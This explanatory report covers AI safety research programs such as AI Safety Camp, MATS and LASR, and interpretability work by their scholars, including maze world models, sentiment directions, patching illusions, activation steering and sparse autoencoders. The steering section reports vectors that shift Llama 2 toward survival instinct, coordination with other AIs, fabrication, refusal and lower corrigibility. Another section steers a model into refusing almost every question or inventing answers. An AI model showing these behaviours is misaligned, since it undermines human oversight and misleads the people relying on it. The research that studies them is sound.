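The weakness is that these two results come from different models. The smaller model had the head but no clear map, and the experiments on the larger one didn't show that it used its map to choose a path. The team found that the map became clearer during the periods of training when the model's performance improved fastest, which they called suggestive but incomplete evidence. A better test would be to edit the map and see whether the path changes, but attempts to do this with the probes had little success.

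### What became of the maze project

The team proposed a continuation for the 2024 camp, and several members kept working with new collaborators. In December 2024, Spies, Edwards and colleagues reported the missing evidence in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two better models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and used sparse autoencoders instead of probes.

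In the text version of a maze, a semicolon follows each pair of connected squares. Attention heads in the first layer gathered the two squares' information at that semicolon. In one model, the autoencoder found a single feature for each connection. Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make the model draw its path through the wall between those squares.

The other model represented each connection with two features, one specific to the connection and one that appeared at all semicolons. This probably explains the earlier failures. A probe finds one direction that predicts a connection, and in a model like this one, pushing the activations along that direction also disturbs the general feature. Even with the right features, adding a connection in this model worked in only 35% of cases. Removing one always failed, but that wasn't a fair test of the method,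 because the mazes already had more connections than the model could handle.

Neither paper found the search process the team had set out to find. A model can have an accurate map and use it without comparing possible routes in advance.

The project still did very well for a part-time camp. All nine team members are among the first paper's 12 authors, and a NeurIPS workshop accepted the paper. The team also released its maze generator as a software library, which *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes in its account of earlier maze research. One member went straight to MATS that summer. Holton sees MATS as the natural next step after AI Safety Camp for many participants.

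But the work took far more time than the camp provided. Nine people working ten hours a week for 15 weeks comes to 1,350 hours, slightly more than the combined hours four MATS scholars would have worked that summer. The camp ended in June, the first paper came out in December, and the causal result took another year. The project's lead was writing a thesis on the subject, which must have helped, and most camp projects don't have a lead like that.

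### Cheaper and easier to join, with thinner supervision

Participants in online programs don't have to move or get a visa, and they can fit ten hours a week around a degree or a job. SPAR doesn't require research experience and reports that many successful mentees had none. AI Safety Camp presents itself as a program for people outside the Bay Area and London. When stipend money was short, its organizers planned to give priority to participants from low- and middle-income countries (*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*).

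AI Safety Camp is also cheap. According to its *Funding case*, $70,000 would pay three organizers to run 35 projects without stipends, and $300,000 would cover 40 projects and stipends for more than 150 people. That is at most $2,000 a person, compared with the $35,000 that MATS asked donors for per additional scholar in 2025. The MATS figure covers several times as many hours, so the gap is smaller per hour, but still large.

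The savings come largely from providing less supervision. Two people ran the 2024 camp, which had 159 participants by the end. They described giving feedback on proposals as their biggest bottleneck, and had no time to follow every team closely. If a lead dropped out, the team was more or less on its own. This nearly happened in 2023 to a team of 11 studying how people can think and write with language models. According to AI Safety Camp, the lead fell ill at the start and often had other commitments later. The members split into six smaller projects and built several working tools, but a less resourceful group could easily have broken up.

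For 2026, AI Safety Camp required leads to spend at least ten hours a week on their projects, and a lead who works alongside the team is easier to reach than a MATS mentor whose scholars get two hours each. The team may still lack someone with enough experience to see when an experiment can't answer the question. SPAR mentors tend to know more, but one who spends four hours a week on a team of four has only an hour for each person.

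Part-time teams also seem less likely to finish a paper. At the end of the 2023 camp, most teams had a blog post, a draft or slides, and most were still working. LASR Labs reports that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its papers from summer 2024. For spring 2025, it reports a 50% acceptance rate at NeurIPS itself. The comparison somewhat favors LASR, because the camp's summaries date from its last days, while conferences take months to decide, and because LASR selects people who are ready for full-time research. Still, a team with 520 hours per person and a paper as its only goal should finish more often.

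LASR needed a bigger budget than the camp's to do this. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010, which would pay 20 stipends of £11,000 and leave about £10,000 for everything else.

### Does AI Safety Camp produce researchers?

In January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research published the most detailed assessment of the camp. They looked up the careers of 101 people from its fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Not counting the camp project, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whom the camp had plausibly turned toward AI safety.

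They also surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 people answered, about 10% of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't answer, those four would be 1.6% of all participants.

Holton and Yagudin estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants become new researchers. Assuming about 100 participants a year, they put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. Applying the same percentages to the later budget of $300,000 for 150 people gives $20,000 to $40,000.

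These estimates could be too generous. People who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have published anyway. AI Safety Camp commissioned the study, and Arb's directors are former participants, though Holton investigated independently. More importantly for interpretability, the assessment doesn't separate results by research topic, and it stops two editions before the maze project. The camp grew from 32 ordinary team members in its fourth edition to about 130 in its ninth, so results from the early editions may not apply to later ones. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good but saw no particular reason to believe in its current quality. A former participant replied that MATS could not have replaced the camp for them, and that the camp was deliberately trying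 to work without established mentors.

The organizers' list of alumni jobs includes two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, two employees of Timaeus, and a founder and an employee of Leap Laboratories, all of which do interpretability work. The list doesn't show how much the camp contributed to these careers. The organizers also count $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp, but nearly $600,000 of that went to one 2023 project on AI regulation.

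LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It doesn't say how many people that covers or what they were doing before, so the figure can't be compared with Arb's 5% to 10%, which is meant to count only people who would otherwise have done something else. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, its first round under the new organization Kairos, and 137 a year later, when it also added biosecurity. These counts don't show how many teams finished their projects or how many mentees became researchers.

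### Growth and closure

By 2026 the full-time programs looked secure. Pivotal ran its seventh cohort from February to April, ERA held its fellowship from July to September, and LASR Labs has scheduled its next round for January 11 to April 9, 2027.

AI Safety Camp has come close to closing several times. In early 2024 its organizers warned that they would have to stop running it if they couldn't raise more money. They raised just enough for the two of them to run one more edition, and an eleventh followed from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked donors for at least $20,000 to run the next one. In late January 2026, with 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing.

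## What did scholars discover about circuits and internal directions?

Scholars in the early MATS cohorts found that small networks trained on related tasks use the same algorithm but implement it with different components. They also found that language models represent sentiment largely along a single direction. Others learned to steer a network by adding to its activations. Two scholars showed how an experiment that changes a model's behavior can point to a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

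A direction is a fixed way of combining the numbers in an activation. Suppose an activation had three numbers, and the sum of the first two rose whenever a text was positive in tone. That sum would measure how far the activation lies along one direction. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Many researchers expect models to represent most features as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis.

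### One algorithm, different parts

Findings about one small network are more useful if other networks work the same way. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested it on networks small enough to explain almost completely. Nanda supervised Chughtai, who worked on the project as a scholar in the extension after summer 2022. The project began with a conversation at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw the connection to representation theory, a branch of mathematics.

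Each network learned to combine the elements of a group. A group is a collection of operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a clock hand or the ways of shuffling five cards. Given two operations, a and b, the network had to output the single operation, ab, that has the same effect as doing both in sequence.

Representation theory writes each operation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks did the following, where ρ(a) is the matrix for a:

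1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, gives the logit for c.

logit(c) = trace of ρ(ab) × ρ(c⁻¹)

If c is the right answer, undoing it returns everything to where it started, and the trace reaches its maximum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 × cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, gives a trace of 2 × cos 360° = 2, while 3 gives about 1.73 and 8 gives −2. Nanda's earlier network for addition, which turned numbers into rotations, used a special case of this algorithm.

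The main experiment used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network relied on two representations. The sign is a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Of the network's 128 hidden neurons, 7 worked on the sign, 119 worked on the standard representation, and 2 were always off.

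When Chughtai and colleagues then erased the standard representation of ab, the network's loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Erasing parts that the theory treated as noise did no harm and sometimes helped. The evidence is weakest for the second step. The product ρ(ab) explained only 11% of the variation in the 119 standard neurons, and most of the variation reflected a and b separately. The erasure tests support the claim that only the product matters, but the team gave an explicit account of how neurons multiply only for the simplest case, in which each matrix is a single number.

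### Why different runs learned different representations

The team found the same algorithm in two types of network, trained on seven groups. But when they trained the five-object network 50 times from different random starts, the runs differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The sign and standard representations were the most common pair. Some runs learned five-dimensional representations, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

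The scholars had expected networks to learn the simplest representations. This was partly true, since networks usually learned the sign representation first. It is easy to learn, but alone it only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. Yet many runs learned more complex representations than they needed. Networks also tended to learn the standard representation rather than another four-dimensional one that would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

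Several representations lead to the right answer, so training can succeed with any of them. The data and architecture stayed the same, so the random starting weights presumably determine which one a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues did not identify the exact cause, but suggested that the starting weights might already contain a rough version of that representation.

They called the result evidence that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not specific circuits (strong universality). A researcher who has explained one of these networks knows what to look for in the next but still has to check which version it learned. The study didn't test language models or practical tasks, but it still meets Nanda's stricter 2025 standard for circuit studies fairly well because it compared many networks.

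### A direction for sentiment

Researchers don't have a mathematical theory that lists a language model's possible solutions in advance. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) started from sentiment, a feature they already understood, and looked for it in the activations. Oskar Hollinsworth listed MATS as an affiliation and Curt Tigges listed the research organization EleutherAI, but Nanda mentored both through MATS.

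They filled a template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activations at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods compares two averages:

direction = average activation at positive adjectives − average activation at negative adjectives

Three other methods were a linear probe, a clustering algorithm and principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the activations vary most. The fifth was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching activations along it changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from the five methods had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Identical directions would score 1, and a random direction scored at most 0.02.

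This agreement shows that the direction separates positive from negative words, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the team patched only the part of an activation that lies along the direction. For example, when the model reads "This movie was great", they can insert the sentiment value from "This movie was terrible". The table shows how often this reversed the answer of Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labeled movie reviews.

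| How they found the direction | Answers reversed, template reviews | Answers reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives therefore affected how the model judged real reviews, though the simpler methods reversed at most about one answer in six. DAS's lead in the table is harder to interpret because DAS trains on the same kind of effect that the test measures. Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS might fit one dataset too closely or push activations into states that never occur normally.

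They also found that models collect sentiment at punctuation marks. In one test, the model read that John loves parties and Mark hates them, then had to predict how John felt about an invitation. Patching the phrases about parties but not the commas after them reduced the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with periods, the team added irrelevant text after each phrase. With 22 extra tokens, the periods mattered 15% more than the phrases.

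The same thing happened with real reviews. The team chose reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18 points. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found one general sentiment direction or the common part of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this question. It cites Di Palma and colleagues (2025), who supported the earlier finding by reading sentiment with simple classifiers across the layers and sizes of the LLaMA models. But it also explains that a single direction may miss part of the representation, since the direction researchers find can change with their data and how they train the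 probe. The study uses pairs of texts about the same event to test whether the way a text expresses sentiment also matters. It still begins by looking for a shared direction, so the 2023 result remains a useful approximation.

### How a patch can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't store the relevant information there. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were MATS scholars. Nanda supervised them and came up with the original idea and the example below.

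The example is a tiny network that receives a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third value carries the signal. The first also copies x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

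The researcher then tries a direction v that mixes the first and second values equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The rule for patching along a direction of length 1 is:

patched activation = original + (source's position along v − original's position along v) × v

The two positions are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The first value differs between the two runs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second value, which affects the output. This pathway is inactive on every normal input, even though the result makes it look as if v had carried x all along.

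Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John, Mary and the bag. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass along whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads use this information. The MLP in layer 8, which sits between these two groups of heads, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction there that seemed to carry the name's position, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

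| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

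A reduction above 100% means the model came to favor the wrong name on average. The MLP layer turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. The suspicious direction depended heavily on those dimensions. Patching the whole layer, which should have included any real signal, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

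The team then replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the answer, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

The problem also affects research on where models store facts. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along certain directions in the larger GPT-2 XL opened a dormant pathway and made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They showed that this kind of patching is closely related to a popular method of editing facts by changing one layer's weights. This helps explain why editing can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

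They recommended searching in the residual stream, where a patch is harder to bypass, and checking more than the final answer. For example, they identified which heads wrote to the direction they trusted, and compared that direction with the one the name movers were most sensitive to.

### The Stanford reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included the developers of DAS, objected to calling the effect an illusion. They argued that the test would also reject the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone accepted as the real signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction lost 80% of its effect.

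This figure depends on using the second part at its reduced length. If that part is scaled up to length 1, as the patching rule requires, the output is 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the misleading one. Only one combination of hidden values reaches the output in this network, and removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves that same combination. The example shows how the problem arises, but not how to detect it. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that the example's distinctions were artificial, since rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction look like the real one.

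The disagreement about GPT-2 is more important. Wu and colleagues thought DAS had found nothing in the MLP layer because only 4.2% of answers were reversed. They also thought the logit difference could exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference would fall by about 50% even though the answer stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so three with an effect of that size could together reverse the answer. GPT-2 small starts out strongly favoring the right name, so a reduction of nearly half is a substantial change.

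The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have produced a direction that only returns the other answer. The names experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they reversed about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP layer, close to the original results. Both groups also expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. Wu and colleagues regard them as real facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues conceded that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but considered this unlikely, partly because random weights produced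 the same effect. Makelov and colleagues' reading is safer for anyone who wants to know how a model normally works, because the patch creates a state that the model doesn't reach by itself.

### The maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the goals of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. MATS supported Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, two of the four equal first authors, and Alex Turner supervised the project. The agent's network received mazes as pictures, while the AI Safety Camp team's transformer received them as text.

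Other researchers had trained the agent with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the corner. Heading for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The team first tried to predict which way the agent would go at the fork between the two routes. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork, they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team accounted for walking distance, so cheese that looks close seems to attract the agent.

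About halfway through the network, activations form 128 grids called channels. The team found by eye that 11 of them marked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced those channels' activations with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

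They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer. The agent then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

The team calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. The team interpreted these vectors as acting on the agent's motivation. But subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view, so it may have stopped the agent from detecting the cheese without changing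 its goals.

### From mazes to language models

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used the same kind of subtraction to control text. Mini was the only author to list MATS as an affiliation. The method needs two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate":

new activation = activation + c × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate")

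The difference in parentheses is the steering vector, and c sets its strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (1, 4), and the two prompts produced the activations (3, 2) and (1, 3). The steering vector would be (2, −1), and with c = 2 the new activation would be (5, 2). The model then continues its computation as usual, without retraining.

The unsteered model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions.

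Some of the other effects were small. In a later version of the paper, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, a model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112 but made its text less fluent. For the newer LLaMA-3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Users also have to find a suitable layer and strength, and some vectors don't work. Turner and colleagues tried different prompt pairs until they found good ones and showed the most convincing of three outputs, so their examples are better than typical results.

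### Contrastive activation addition

The two prompts in a single pair can differ in accidental ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the effect of these differences by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Nina Panickssery was a scholar in summer 2023, and the mentors Turner and Hubinger were co-authors. The paper includes thanks to the MATS team but doesn't identify which other authors, if any, were scholars.

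Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Agreeing counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answer letters:

steering vector = average of (activation for the matching answer − activation for the opposite answer)

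The researchers add a multiple of this vector at every position after the user's prompt. The table shows the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behavior, averaged over 50 new questions.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
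| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector had a large effect on most behaviors, but it slightly reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it. Steering could also add to the effect of written instructions. With a prompt to be corrigible, the model scored 0.79, and adding the vector raised the score to 0.93.

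The results for free-form answers were less consistent. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers of the smaller 7B model showed each behavior. Adding the vector for immediate rewards raised the rating for that behavior from 1.65 to 4.38, but the refusal vector had almost no effect in either direction. Stronger steering made the text worse, which limited how strongly the researchers could steer the model. They also acknowledged that better prompts or more careful retraining might have narrowed the method's advantage.

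Panickssery and colleagues described the harm to the model's general abilities as minimal. On a test of general knowledge with two possible answers, the unsteered model gave the right one an average probability of 0.63. Most vectors changed this by no more than 0.02 when added, but subtracting the vector for making up facts, as someone who wanted a more truthful model would do, lowered it to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

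Later researchers still found single directions useful, as in the 2024 study of refusal that Nanda recommends to beginners. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended contrastive activation addition to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trying every layer in all three model sizes to see how the effect changes with scale. It tested only refusal, and because the Llama 2 models date from 2023, the effects may differ in size in current models.

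## What did scholars contribute to sparse autoencoders and shared tools?

Participants in these programs helped show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on language models, and later found some of the method's most serious faults. A MATS participant was one of three joint lead authors of an early paper on this use of SAEs, published in September 2023. Over the next year and a half, other participants applied SAEs to new parts of the model, found that many SAE features fail to activate on some inputs they seem to cover, and changed the training method to reduce these failures. Participants also helped build software that other researchers use.

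### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a model's activation, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, c, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

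reconstruction = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one feature's direction, and b is a list of small adjustments called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many later SAEs use one matrix for the encoder and another for the decoder, but otherwise work the same way. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (squared difference between x and the reconstruction) + α × (sum of the strengths in c)

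The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and α sets how much it counts.

Suppose an activation has two numbers but the model packs three features into it, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is (2, 0) and each bias is −0.1. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, adds the bias and gets 1.9 for A and −1.1 for both B and C. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so c = (1.9, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies A by 1.9 and returns (1.9, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.1², or 0.01. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 and the total loss is 0.20.

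A different SAE might rebuild (2, 0) perfectly by adding two features, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with strength 2. Its error would be zero, but its penalty would be 0.1 × 4, or 0.40. Training therefore favors the first solution, which uses one feature and has a small error. Researchers hope the features they find this way are the ones the model uses.

### The 2023 paper

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had tried sparse autoencoders in a 2022 report, before he mentored at MATS. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, then applied them to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly on the residual stream. Cunningham listed MATS as an affiliation and thanked the program for its help. The paper doesn't say which MATS stream he was in, but it was probably Sharkey's, since Sharkey was a co-author.

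The team needed a way to score thousands of features without reading examples of each one, so they used a method from OpenAI:

1. Find the 20 text fragments in which the feature is most active, and show five of them to GPT-4.
2. Ask GPT-4 to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict how active the feature will be at each token of ten other fragments, five with high activation and five chosen at random.
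4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the explanation predicted the feature perfectly. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

They compared SAE features with the individual numbers in the activation, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer SAE features scored little better than the alternatives. The team suggested that the scoring may partly explain this, because late features are often easier to explain by their effect on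 the output, which GPT-4 didn't see.

They also patched features in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag. They had to patch fewer SAE features than principal components to change the model's answer by a given amount. This is better evidence that the features matter to the model's output, though it concerns only one task.

The SAEs lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, where many features never activated.

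Anthropic published a similar result, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023, the month given in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). The two papers appeared within weeks of each other, so most of the work must have happened in parallel. A small group with one MATS participant could keep pace with a large company because training one of these SAEs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

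### What attention heads do

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attention layers. Nanda suggested the project and supervised it with Arthur Conmy, and MATS supported part of the work.

They trained each SAE on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long list. Each feature's direction therefore divides into one piece per head, and the length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes. If the pieces for three heads have lengths 6, 3 and 1, the first head's share is 60%.

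Krzyzanowski used these shares to find the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and inspected them by hand. Only 14 heads had ten features that were all closely related to one another, so the team concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. One head, for example, both copies digits from earlier in a text and helps complete web addresses. The team confirmed this without an SAE by disabling each head in that layer in turn and finding that this one mattered most for both tasks.

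They also investigated why models have several induction heads. The SAE features suggested that two such heads in layer 5 differ in how much repetition activates them. They again tested this without the SAE, taking real passages in which at least two tokens in a row had repeated and changing one token so that only a single token matched. One head's attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's stayed at 0.43.

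Their best result filled a gap in Wang and colleagues' account of the John and Mary circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that some heads pass along a signal about the repeated name's position, but not what the signal contained. Three SAE features suggested that it records whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". The team tested this by patching in activations from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions. When the name's position relative to "and" stayed the same, 93% of the effect on the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", just 43% remained.

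In each of these cases, the scholars used the SAE to form a hypothesis that they could test by other means. The findings are therefore more reliable than the scholars' interpretations of the features, which they judged by eye from small samples.

### Does a model know whom it knows?

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used SAEs to study why models make up facts. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso did the work as part of MATS, with Nanda as a co-author. They didn't need to train their own SAEs because Google DeepMind had released a large set, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models.

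They asked the models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about something right, they counted it as known, and if it got them all wrong, as unknown. They then compared how often each SAE feature was active on known and unknown names:

score = (share of known names that activate the feature) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

To find features that weren't specific to one subject, such as basketball, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. The top-ranked feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan", and the one for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the middle layers.

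The scholars then added the "unknown" direction to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, the same operation Turner used for steering in his experiments. The model refused to answer almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer with the "known" direction added.

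These additions were about twice as large as the activation itself, so they could have pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. In another experiment, which avoids that problem, the scholars edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The model therefore seems to use something like this direction when it refuses to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

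Google had trained these SAEs on the base model, before the extra training that turned it into a chatbot. Since the directions still controlled refusals in the chatbot, Ferrando and colleagues suggested that the later training had used an existing mechanism.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't explain how a layer computes its output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a variant that explains this computation for MLP layers. Dunefsky and Chlenski had a grant from AI Safety Support, which also funded work at MATS, though they don't name the program in their acknowledgments.

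Suppose an MLP layer turns the number 3 into 10. An SAE on the layer's output receives 10 and has to return 10. A transcoder receives 3 and has to return 10, so it has to imitate the layer's computation. Its loss is:

loss = (squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The encoder, the decoder and the penalty work as in an SAE. Only the target is different.

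This makes it easier to trace circuits. If a researcher has SAE features before and after an MLP layer, the connection between them passes through thousands of neurons, each of which may switch on or off depending on the text. A connection found in one sentence might not exist in the next. With transcoders, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

contribution = (strength of the earlier feature) × (match between its output direction and the later feature's input direction)

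For example, an earlier feature might respond to Polish surnames and a later one to surnames in general. If the earlier feature has a strength of 3 and the match between them is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the later feature. In a text without Polish surnames it contributes 0, but the match is still 0.5. A researcher can calculate the match from the weights alone.

The researchers tested this by trying to identify features without seeing the text that activated them. They traced one feature in GPT-2 small back to simpler features for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames and years, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

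They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features, without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs at preserving the model's predictions, but they had tuned one training setting, the learning rate, only for transcoders.

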